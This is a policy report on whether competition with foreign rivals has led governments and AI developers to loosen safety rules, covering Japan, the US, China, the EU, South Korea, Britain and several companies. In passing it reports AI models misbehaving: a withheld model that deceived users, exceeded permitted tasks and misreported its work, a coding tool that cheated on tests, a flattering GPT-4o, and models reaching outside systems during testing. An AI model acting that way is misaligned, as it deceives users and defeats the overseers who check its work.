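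People may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, therefore used tests of automatic associations as well as ordinary questions. They compared the faculty of one American and one Japanese university. The Japanese faculty had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and associated weapons more strongly with robots. The researchers thought history, economic structure and government policy explained Japan's use of robots better than attitudes did.

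In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, one of the highest shares in the survey, while the Japanese share was much lower. Since Americans were more positive about robots in one study but more worried about AI in another, it is hard to explain either result by a lasting national attitude to machines.

Worry about AI doesn't predict use either. Americans were more worried than the Japanese, but Japan's communications ministry found that 68.8% of people in the United States had used generative AI in fiscal 2024, compared with 26.7% in Japan. Many Japanese may not have seen what AI could do for them.

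*AIの現状と課題* (Watanabe, 2025) says that organisations in Japan use little AI because they do not see the benefits, worry about errors, and have few in-house computer specialists. It attributes Japan's weakness in developing AI to shortages of investment, skilled people and training data, to the language, and, last on the list, to Japanese caution. These are one expert's judgments, but money and training could partly solve the problems they describe.

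Japan's ageing population explains the government's enthusiasm for AI better than a love of robots does, because the country cannot find enough nurses or lorry drivers. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people, according to the Cabinet Office's presentation *AI政策の現状* (2026). The presentation also includes an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the labour of 12 million workers.

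Japan's habit of governing by advice better explains why its AI law had no penalties in 2025 than its ageing population does. A government in a hurry to replace missing workers could do so under strict rules or loose ones. The lack of a frontier AI company in Japan helps explain why ministers are now willing to add penalties.

### Looser and stricter at once

Japan has given up some precautions to catch up. The clearest example is the privacy amendment, which ministers wanted in order to help AI development. The government is also considering whether AI could do some of the work now reserved for lawyers and tax advisers, according to Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI*. The government's draft keeps humans responsible for the results. But the expert council hopes to finish the basic principles in 2026 and expects to keep discussing legal liability until about June 2027, so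 people could be using AI for this work before it is settled who must pay for its mistakes.

Japan is moving toward stricter rules for the most capable models. It proposed duties and penalties in the same month that it set itself the goal of third place in AI. This contradicts a simple version of the race argument, in which a country trying to catch up should avoid burdening its developers.

The new duties would burden Japanese developers very little. Jiji Press thought the likely targets were ChatGPT and Claude, and a Korean newspaper added Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Japan's citizens would be safer, and foreign companies would do most of the work. Japan is also too far behind to win a race to the frontier by taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a similar laggard, which waits because a gamble has almost no chance of success.

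Rivalry also seems to have had little influence on the decision to tighten the rules. Ministers were responding to models that could find security holes and to companies that would not answer questions. A country with no AI industry might have done the same. Japan is therefore good evidence that a government can promote and regulate AI at the same time, but weak evidence about what a government does when its own company is close to leading the field.

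A better test may eventually come if a model from Noetra or Sakana becomes powerful and popular enough to fall under the new rules, because a Japanese company would then have to spend time and money on each duty. The duty to block dangerous answers would be especially hard for Sakana to meet, since it cannot block answers from a model running on a customer's own computer once it has published the weights. The government plans to put the technical details in guidelines so that it can change them as models improve. This could also let officials ease the rules for a national champion without asking parliament.

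## Have the United States, China and other governments loosened safety rules to compete?

American officials have loosened some AI rules and said openly they did so to stay ahead of foreign competitors. But the rules they removed had required little of AI developers, and in 2026 the same officials began to ask for some precautions again. China kept its binding rules on public AI services, Europe postponed some requirements and added a ban, and South Korea began to regulate the most powerful models.

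Three questions help show whether a government has loosened safety rules to compete: which rule changed, whether officials gave foreign competition as the reason, and what developers had to do differently afterwards. A government can talk about a race without changing any rule, and a rule change may not affect what developers have to do.

### The American repeal of 2025

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report to the government. According to the order's text on GovInfo, the government's document archive, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any model had used at the time. Companies had to report how they protected the training process and the model's weights, and the results of tests for whether the model could do dangerous things, such as help to make biological weapons,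 find security holes or copy itself. But Biden did not require a model to pass the tests, so a company could report an alarming result and still release the model.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. It made "global AI dominance" national policy and told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that hindered that goal. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House said Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". Trump also wanted AI free of "ideological bias", a goal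 unrelated to foreign competition.

The repeal loosened safety rules, but only slightly. Developers no longer had to show their test results to the federal government, but they had never had to delay a release because of those results. The repeal therefore reduced the government's information more than it reduced public protection.

### A plan for winning the race

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan opens with Trump's view that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. Officials proposed removing federal rules that hindered AI, steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and reviewing investigations the consumer protection agency had begun under Biden.

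Other parts of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies) would add precautions. They include a DARPA research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and more work on testing them. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It supports safety research partly because that research would let the armed forces use AI more.

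They also encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, because foreign businesses and universities might adopt them as a standard. This is a clear case of international competition discouraging a precaution, since developers cannot recall weights after publishing them. But officials left the decision to each company. The plan consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. It added almost no requirements for developers and removed few beyond those Trump had already repealed.

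### The safety institute becomes a standards centre

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whose tests of DeepSeek's models are described above. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists new tasks for the centre that are meant to help the United States compete: assessing the AI of hostile countries, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and helping the United States dominate international standards.

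Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was more accurate about testing. Like the old institute, CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model, but early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. Carvao was right that the purpose had changed. An institute that lobbies other governments against strict rules may reduce precautions abroad while it continues to test models at home.

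### The effort to override state laws

States passed most of the new American AI laws. California enacted one in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry and the White House have tried several times to stop states from passing such laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

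Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He also argued that 50 different sets of state rules would burden start-ups and that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models.

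Because a president cannot repeal state laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team that would challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws they judged onerous. He wanted Congress to pass a national standard that exempted child safety laws.

This pressure worked in at least one state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

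In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 law, but no court had ruled yet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law despite the industry's request that the governor veto it. By late November 2026, Congress had not overridden any state's AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

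The industry can argue for one national AI rule without citing competition with China or any other country. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimates that such a rule would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it from taxes on the growth it expects from faster use of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, mostly argued at a December debate that conflicting rules are expensive, especially for small companies.

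Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Congress may now move towards stricter rules. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would have set national duties for the largest developers and stopped states from adding their own on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. The new version would also require audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

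### The order that Trump postponed

Competition with China affected American rules most visibly during two weeks in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic showed what Mythos Preview could do, White House staff drafted an order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Officials invited company executives to a signing on May 21 but cancelled it about three hours beforehand.

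Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American development and hand China the lead.

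Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Musk denied pressing for the order to be shelved, according to PYMNTS. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation for the cancellation, saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

Trump signed a revised executive order on AI on June 2. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) noted that the main change was to cut the government's access period from 90 days to about a month. Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency uses secret tests of models' skill at cyberattacks to decide which are capable enough to be covered. A developer may then give the government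 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any compulsory licence or approval.

The American lead over the best open-weight Chinese models is only three or four months, but a 90-day wait delays sales much more than research, because a developer can keep working on its next model while the government tests the finished one. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the delay would have been a real drawback and still think the order was about as mild as a response to frontier AI could be. They also object that the government might not have enough testers, as companies had recently released six models in three months.

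The argument about China probably helped to shorten the review, but the timing depended on who had spoken to the president. China did not fall further behind between May 21 and June 2, so fear of losing the lead gave Trump as much reason not to sign in June as in May. His own supporters were also pressing him to do more. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had asked him to make testing compulsory.

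The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concluded that the order formally imposes no obligations on developers. It is also hard to know what developers have agreed to. The administration discussed its testing framework with four companies in August, and in September a coalition was still asking officials to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

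### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives lead Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, or in OpenAI's case hold the office of president. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems by themselves.
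2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's signatories responded more to accidents than to China. In the previous months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. If the companies keep their promises, the accord will add precautions.

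The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Hindustan Times reported that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose an evaluator that sets easy tests. In Gan's model, audits like these make AI somewhat safer but do not slow a race. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law one day. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

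At the same event, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. He was in effect describing a race, and telling executives who had promised to police themselves that nothing mattered as much as speed. In the formal models, that belief makes such a promise hard to keep.

### China's binding rules

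China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must use lawful training data, protect personal information and keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

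Regulators had loosened these rules before they took effect. The April 2023 draft, released a few months after ChatGPT appeared, required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version requires them only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempts research and any model that the Chinese public cannot use. Officials said they wanted to give equal weight to development and security. They did not name a foreign rival, but they encouraged "independent innovation" in chips and algorithms, which at least hints at one.

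A Chinese national standard in effect since November 2025 says companies should test their AI services using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of privacy. Chinese developers thus face strict rules, but the rules cover little of what worries people about frontier models. For example, a model could pass the tests easily and still be very good at attacking computer networks.

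Chinese officials do talk about those dangers. In 2024 a government standards committee issued a voluntary safety framework, which experts expanded in 2025. The framework includes the risk that people lose control of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state both to support AI research and to monitor its risks more closely.

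But China has been slow to turn this concern into duties for developers. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Officials may have wanted to spare Chinese companies the burden of such a law, or they may have preferred narrow rules that they can revise quickly, the approach they took with earlier internet technologies.

### Open models after DeepSeek

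In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public model at reasoning and cost far less to use. Its success made publishing weights the usual strategy for Chinese companies. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for keeping models closed, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 that June.

Chinese companies could release open models without any change to China's rules. The 2023 measures govern services offered to the public in China, so they do little to control how people abroad use a model after downloading it. The companies also had commercial reasons to release open models, because few foreign customers knew them and giving a model away is a cheap way to become known. The government has encouraged open models because they spread Chinese technology, but it did not have to force companies to release them.

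On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* reports that companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good at the work. The chairs called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later could take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

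These proposals would affect precautions in opposite ways. Keeping a model that nobody has properly examined out of a power station is a precaution, and national rivalry has made politicians more eager to take it. Publishing more American model weights to compete with Chinese ones would mean giving up control over how people use the models.

### What China's leaders are racing for

People who study China disagree about whether its leaders are trying to build the most advanced AI first or to use good AI as widely as possible. The answer matters because a country that mainly wants wide use loses much less by coming second.

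Government documents mostly support the view that China wants AI to be widely used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, health care and government, and AGI is not its goal. Rendall and colleagues similarly doubted that China was determined to race.

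Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company is aiming for AGI, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was its primary objective. The state backs both companies. A government that publicly promotes useful applications could privately hope that one of its companies will reach AGI first, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

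Most likely, Chinese officials want factories and hospitals to use AI now, while some of the companies they support are trying to catch up with the Americans. If so, Trump's belief in a contest with no second place describes Chinese laboratories better than Chinese policy. American officials who assume that the whole Chinese state is racing to build AGI may give up precautions to beat a competitor with other priorities. Their predecessors made a similar mistake when they misjudged Germany's work on an atomic bomb.

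### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The European Union has the broadest binding AI law among these governments. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024. Aletihad (2026) contrasted the Act, which requires safety testing and incident reports for the most powerful models, with the Biden order that Trump had scrapped. In July 2026 the Union amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Those due in August 2026 will now start on December 2, 2027, and those due in August 2027 will start on August 2, 2028.

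High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan and those that control safety in machines and medical devices. The European Commission justified the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to make European business more competitive. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of its own regulation. In July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

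Foreign competition was therefore one reason for the delay, and affected companies cited it in their lobbying. But the delay applies to the part of the European law that has least to do with frontier AI. It mostly helps banks, employers and manufacturers, which now have 12 to 16 more months before they must check and document their systems. The duties for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Mistral build, began in August 2025 and were not postponed.

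The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Lawmakers could be strict about these systems while postponing other duties partly because nobody argued that Europe would fall behind China without them.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI law took effect on January 22, 2026. The government wants the country to be one of the top three AI powers, and most of the law promotes the industry. But it also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to assess and manage the risks of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. No Korean model had reached that level when the law took effect. As in Japan, foreign companies would be the most likely to face the heaviest duties.

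South Korea added duties for AI companies while trying to catch up, then softened the penalties to help domestic companies. The maximum fine for any company is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready.

Britain has postponed an AI law. In February 2025 ministers also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than bias or freedom of speech. The institute still tests frontier models, so the new name probably did little to weaken precautions against the worst accidents.

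More importantly, the British government had not introduced a bill to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models by the end of 2025, although the Labour Party had promised in 2024 to regulate them. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, Britain held back to please an ally that was worried about China rather than to beat a rival of its own.

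### Rivalry and lobbying as causes

| Change | Did officials cite foreign competition? | Effect on developers' legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| US repeal, January 2025 | Yes | They no longer report test results to the federal government |
| US campaign against state laws | Yes | Lighter duties in Colorado; none of Utah's proposed ones |
| US testing order, June 2026 | Yes, as a reason to postpone it | None, because testing is voluntary |
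| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump did, on the same day | None, though companies promised audits |
| China's 2023 rules, final version | Only indirectly | New duties, but lighter than in the draft |
| EU postponement, July 2026 | Partly | High-risk duties start 12 to 16 months later |
| EU ban, December 2026 | No | They must not offer the banned systems |
| South Korea's law, January 2026 | Yes, as a reason to promote AI | New duties, with small fines on hold |
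| Britain's renamed institute | No | None |

All of these governments compete in AI, but not all of them loosened their rules, so national rivalry alone is not enough to cause loosening. A country's position in the race does not explain the difference either. The United States loosened its rules while leading and Europe did so while behind, but South Korea and Japan, which were also behind, made theirs stricter.

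Governments mostly gave way when companies at home complained about a rule's cost, as in Colorado and with Europe's high-risk duties. They found it easier to be strict when a rule mainly burdened foreigners or covered a product that no reputable group wanted to defend. Frightening events also mattered. Mythos led Trump to reconsider government testing, and the break-ins by AI models preceded the accord.

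Lobbying and rivalry are hard to separate because lobbyists use rivalry as an argument. A company sounds more patriotic and less selfish when it tells a president that a rule will help China than when it says the rule will cost it money. The argument seems to work best on officials who already dislike regulation. Trump ordered deregulation across the federal government in January 2025, including in industries where nobody spoke of a race, so he would probably have repealed Biden's AI order even without the rivalry with China. Ninety-nine senators had also heard the argument about China, but they still voted to let states keep regulating AI.

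American policy on chips is stronger evidence that lobbying can matter more than rivalry. An administration that cared above all about staying ahead of China would be reluctant to sell it advanced chips. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped.

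## Have developers cut safety work because of foreign rivals?

Since 2023, AI companies have shortened their tests and withdrawn some safety promises. Several have given competition as a reason, but rarely foreign competition specifically. Some have also delayed or weakened their products for safety reasons while foreign rivals were catching up. The evidence that foreign rivalry has made developers cut existing precautions is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that it discourages them from taking larger ones.

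To show that a foreign rival led a developer to cut corners, we would want to find that:

- the developer dropped or shortened a particular precaution;
- it gave the foreign rival as its reason, ideally in a document written before the decision;
- the change came soon after a foreign advance; and
- competition at home does not explain the change just as well.

A cut to safety work that comes soon after a foreign advance is weak evidence that the advance caused it, because companies now release strong models so often that almost any decision follows one. A developer's public explanation is also weak evidence, because China is a convenient excuse. Competition at home is the hardest other explanation to rule out, since the leading American companies' nearest rivals are usually other American companies.

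### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When OpenAI revised the policy in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

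The clause applies to a careless developer in California as much as to one in China. The argument for it is sensible, because once a rival has released a system that helps people build weapons, OpenAI protects fewer people by holding back its own. But if every company reserves the same right, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also written that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

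Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals, and of OpenAI's decision in the same revision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation. Dropping those tests was a reduction in safety precautions, while the clause only allows one. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it makes under the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if that happens.

Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it dropped a promise from its original 2023 policy to stop training more capable models if it could not be certain of making them safe. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

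When Anthropic (2026) published the new policy, it explained that it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but that did not prove they would help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic also said that one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards in the old policy alone. Meeting the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights, meant to stop the most capable foreign spies, would probably require help from the government, which had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth".

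None of these statements names a foreign competitor, but national rivalry may have had an indirect effect. A federal law binding every American developer would have removed much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, and American officials had often cited China as a reason not to regulate. (Anthropic published the change on the day that Hegseth met Amodei about military uses of Claude. That looks like a coincidence, since a complete rewrite takes longer than a day and the Pentagon was asking for something else.)

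The change also removed less than the headlines suggested. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards, although it gave up a promise about the future. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore weakened its commitment because of what it expected its rivals to do, and the same kind of expectation leads competitors in the formal models to take too few precautions.

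The new policy replaces the old promise with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do. Suppose Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could do the work of all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If its competitors do have such models but can all show that they are safe, Anthropic promises to be at least as careful as those competitors.

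These written promises allow a developer to relax a precaution because of a foreign advance. If a Chinese company were about to build a comparable model, that could release Anthropic from its duty to delay. At present, though, OpenAI or Google would probably reach that point first. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it would decide for itself whether to do so.

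### Google's pledge against weapons work

Google is the clearest example of a developer citing foreign competition as a reason for dropping a commitment. After the 2018 protests over Project Maven, the company published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained in a company blog post that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it.

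This case meets most of the conditions. About two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Google dropped a specific commitment that had cost it business, and its executives cited international competition as the reason. But competition at home explains the change at least as well. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude that year. Google was refusing a kind of work that its closest competitors had begun to accept. Google also faced a new president who wanted fewer limits on AI.

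The pledge restricted what Google's customers could do with AI, not how carefully Google tested it. A company can sell software for weapons and still test it thoroughly, as military customers often demand. The change is fairly good evidence that a company will use national rivalry to justify dropping an ethical limit, but much weaker evidence that rivalry makes accidents more likely.

### Less time for testing

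The best evidence that developers have cut corners concerns testing times. Brundage found that the outside testing described in frontier companies' 2025 system cards, the reports they publish with new models, typically lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

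Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, because companies can test models faster as they gain experience. Brundage accepts that this explains part of the change but argues that it cannot explain all of it, because better testing should have left fewer known faults in released models. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that it cheated on coding problems.

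This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The models of 2025 could do far more than those of 2023 and had many more users, so testers had more faults to find and the public had more chances to notice any that testers missed. A better test would compare two similar models from the same company, one tested for months and the other for days, but no company has an obvious reason to run it.

Brundage blames "fierce competition between companies" for the corner-cutting he describes. The timing supports this, because the leading developers in those years were all American, so a company that shortened its tests to remain among them was mainly competing with other American companies. Brundage expects national rivalry to matter more once governments use advanced AI widely for security, because he thinks they will not tolerate being much more cautious than other states. Hegseth's strategy for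 the Pentagon already comes close to what he predicts.

Computer security is a useful check on companies' motives. A developer that worried mainly about China would want to stop China from stealing its models. Yet Brundage cites a 2024 RAND study that found frontier companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. Some of the same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or a few years. He also cites reports that someone hacked OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. Protecting model weights against a state is very difficult, so the companies may have been trying hard and failing. But if they were neglecting security to save time, they were putting commercial speed ahead of the national contest they often mention in public.

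### Precautions that cost something

Developers have also accepted delays when competition was strong. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was almost ready for release, other companies were about to launch theirs, and Amodei was finishing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After nearly a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

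DeepSeek had released R1 only a few weeks before, so an American company would have had a reason to skip a test. The delay was only a week, yet Amodei called the decision painful. Three months later, Anthropic began using stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on some models, and it later described the cost as reasonable.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

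OpenAI's account of the problem shows why safety can conflict with usefulness. Saachi Jain, who heads the company's safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But an agent that tries harder to finish may also ignore its limits. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI could have released the more persistent model anyway and hoped that customers would tolerate these faults.

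OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses do not want a programming agent that lies about its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because an experimental model had got into an Australian health database. The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision shows that competition, foreign or domestic, did not force OpenAI to release a model it considered unsafe, though it does not prove that the company was unusually principled.

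Moonshot, a Chinese company, is a better test of what a foreign developer that is behind will do. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, and leaving dangerous material out of training is one of the few precautions that still has some effect after publication, although a skilled user can weaken this precaution by training the model further.

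Moonshot's precaution lowered its model's score by nearly ten points on a test of skills that customers pay for, because they also help people find and repair security holes. But its previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far more dangerous. Moonshot may also have had a selfish reason for restraint, since a model known for helping hackers would have strengthened the case for the ban on Chinese models that the White House had hinted at in July. If that influenced Moonshot, national rivalry led to more caution in this case.

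Commercial rivalry can also lead developers to adopt safety practices. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023. This pressure works best between companies that want to hire the same people, so it probably has little effect across the Pacific.

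### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, he said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, no particular incident had prompted the decision, and the delay would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. He called the six-week delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

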